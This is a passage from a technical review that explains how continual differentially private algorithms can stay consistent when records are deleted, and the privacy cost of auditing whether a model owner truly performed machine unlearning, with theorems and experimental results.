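- **Consistency, or "retroactivity".** If two histories leave the same surviving data at every step from i onwards, the outputs (aᵢ, …, a_T) must have the same joint distribution.

Suppose one history adds record a at step 1 and two copies of b at step 2, then deletes one copy of b at step 3 and the other at step 5. The exact counts over six steps are 1, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1. A second history contains only a, so its count is always 1. From step 5 on, the two histories have the same surviving data and the same counts, so exact counting is consistent. It is not private, because anyone who compares the counts at steps 4 and 5 can detect the deletion. Conversely, an algorithm that publishes one private answer and ignores every later deletion is private but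 not consistent.

The privacy condition protects one addition or one deletion. A person who joins and later leaves accounts for two changes, so their protection is weaker. With δ = 0, the bound for the two changes together is 2ε.

#### Totals, where consistency is free

An algorithm that only has to be consistent loses no accuracy, since it can recompute its answer at every step, but privacy always requires some error. Kaplan and colleagues therefore ask whether making a private algorithm consistent too must reduce its accuracy further.

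For linear statistics, such as counts and sums, the tree mechanism divides the steps into blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and gives each block one random noise value that never changes. At each step, it publishes the true total plus the noise of the few blocks that together cover exactly the steps so far. At step 7, these are the blocks for steps 1–4, 5–6 and 7.

A new record raises the total by the same amount at every later step until its deletion. Each of those outputs includes exactly one noise value from the blocks that contain the record's arrival step. Shifting these noise values slightly could therefore produce the same outputs without the record, and a similar shift accounts for its deletion. With about a million steps, only 21 blocks contain any given step, so moderate noise is enough to make the outputs plausible with or without the record. Alice's departure still lowers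 the true count from 100 to 99, but the noise obscures the change.

The noise depends on the step number and not on the data, so the outputs depend on the past only through the surviving records. The mechanism is therefore consistent without modification. When it is used as a counter, its error grows roughly as log^1.5 T, which is unavoidable for any private counter. Kaplan and colleagues show that existing private algorithms for *k*-means and *k*-median clustering are consistent for the same reason.

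#### Distinct items, where it is not

Counting the distinct values present is harder because one value can appear and disappear many times. A private algorithm from earlier work tracks how often this happens and adds more noise only when needed. If people only add records, each value appears once and never leaves, and the error grows only as a power of log T.

A consistent algorithm cannot keep such a record. Kaplan and colleagues prove this in three steps:

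1. At any step, a consistent algorithm's output can depend only on the step number and the surviving data, including when each record arrived.
2. A history without deletions could have produced the same surviving data. An algorithm that is accurate on all such histories must therefore be accurate on every history.
3. Earlier work shows that no private algorithm can be that accurate on every history. For ε = 1 and a small enough δ, some histories force an error of at least a constant times T^(1/4).

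An algorithm that is both private and consistent must therefore have an error of this size even for some histories without deletions. If the number of steps grows 10,000-fold, this lower bound grows tenfold. The result applies to the easy histories, on which an algorithm that is private but not consistent does much better. It is not known whether consistency also increases the error on the hardest histories.

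### The privacy cost of an audit

Checking whether a company deleted someone's data means examining the model, which can also expose retained records. In *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026) study an auditor who follows the rules but is curious about the retain set. The model's owner may cheat by applying only a fraction η of the unlearning update, where η = 1 is honest and η = 0 leaves the model unchanged. They argue that if the auditor can only query the model, no general audit can catch this cheating without revealing who is in the retain set.

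Their proof makes several assumptions:

- The loss is strongly convex, and an honest owner uses a one-step Newton-style update.
- The auditor knows the forget set, can draw similar data and sees the model's probabilities with some Gaussian noise.
- The auditor chooses the queries without reference to the retained record whose membership is at stake. Queries designed to avoid exposing retained records would require the auditor to know those records already.

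Let G be the sum of the deleted records' gradients, g the gradient of one retained record and H the matrix of second derivatives. Skipping part of the deletion moves the weights along H⁻¹G, and the presence of the retained record moves them along H⁻¹g. If these directions overlap, a query that responds to one change also responds to the other. The theorem says that

β ≥ min(κ, 1) · (1 − α − α′) − error terms,  with κ = |ρ|/(1 − η) · ‖g‖/‖G‖

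Here α is the chance of passing a cheating owner, α′ is the chance of failing an honest one, and β is how much better than guessing the auditor can tell whether the record was in the training data, from 0 to 1. The lengths of g and G take the curvature H into account, and ρ measures how well their directions align, from −1 to 1. Suppose the owner does half the update, ρ is 0.3, and ‖g‖ is a fifth of ‖G‖. Then κ = 0.12, and if α and α′ sum to 0.1, β is at least 0.108 before subtracting the error terms.

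The error terms weaken the bound. With a fixed number of queries, they vanish as the training set grows, but the effect the auditor is looking for also shrinks. Making more queries to compensate increases the error terms again. The bound may therefore guarantee little for an audit with enough queries to be reliable, so the case for a general trade-off depends heavily on the experiments.

For logistic regression on artificial data with four classes, the leakage consistently exceeded the main term of the bound. Most retained records had an alignment close to zero and were hardly exposed, while a few were much more vulnerable. Larger forget sets reduced the risk to each retained record.

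Tang and colleagues then tested neural networks, which the theorem does not cover. They trained 128 networks on a data set of purchases and 32 on CIFAR-10, with forget sets of 1,000 and 500 records. To simulate cheating, they stopped gradient ascent or SalUn after a fraction of the planned passes. The auditor sent up to 30 randomly chosen queries. More queries made cheating easier to detect but also made a retained record's membership easier to infer. Ten queries were enough to detect an owner who had done only a tenth of the unlearning. On the purchase data, SalUn leaked more than gradient ascent at the same audit accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the trade-off was worse when all the deleted images came from one class, because retained images of that class resemble them.

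Adding noise to the model's answers does not improve this trade-off, because it makes both cheating and membership harder to detect, and an auditor can offset the noise with more queries. A cryptographic proof that the owner ran the unlearning procedure would reveal less about the retain set, but Tang and colleagues cite work showing that dishonest owners can forge some proofs of unlearning. Tang and colleagues know of no audit that reliably catches cheating, resists forgery and keeps the retain set private.
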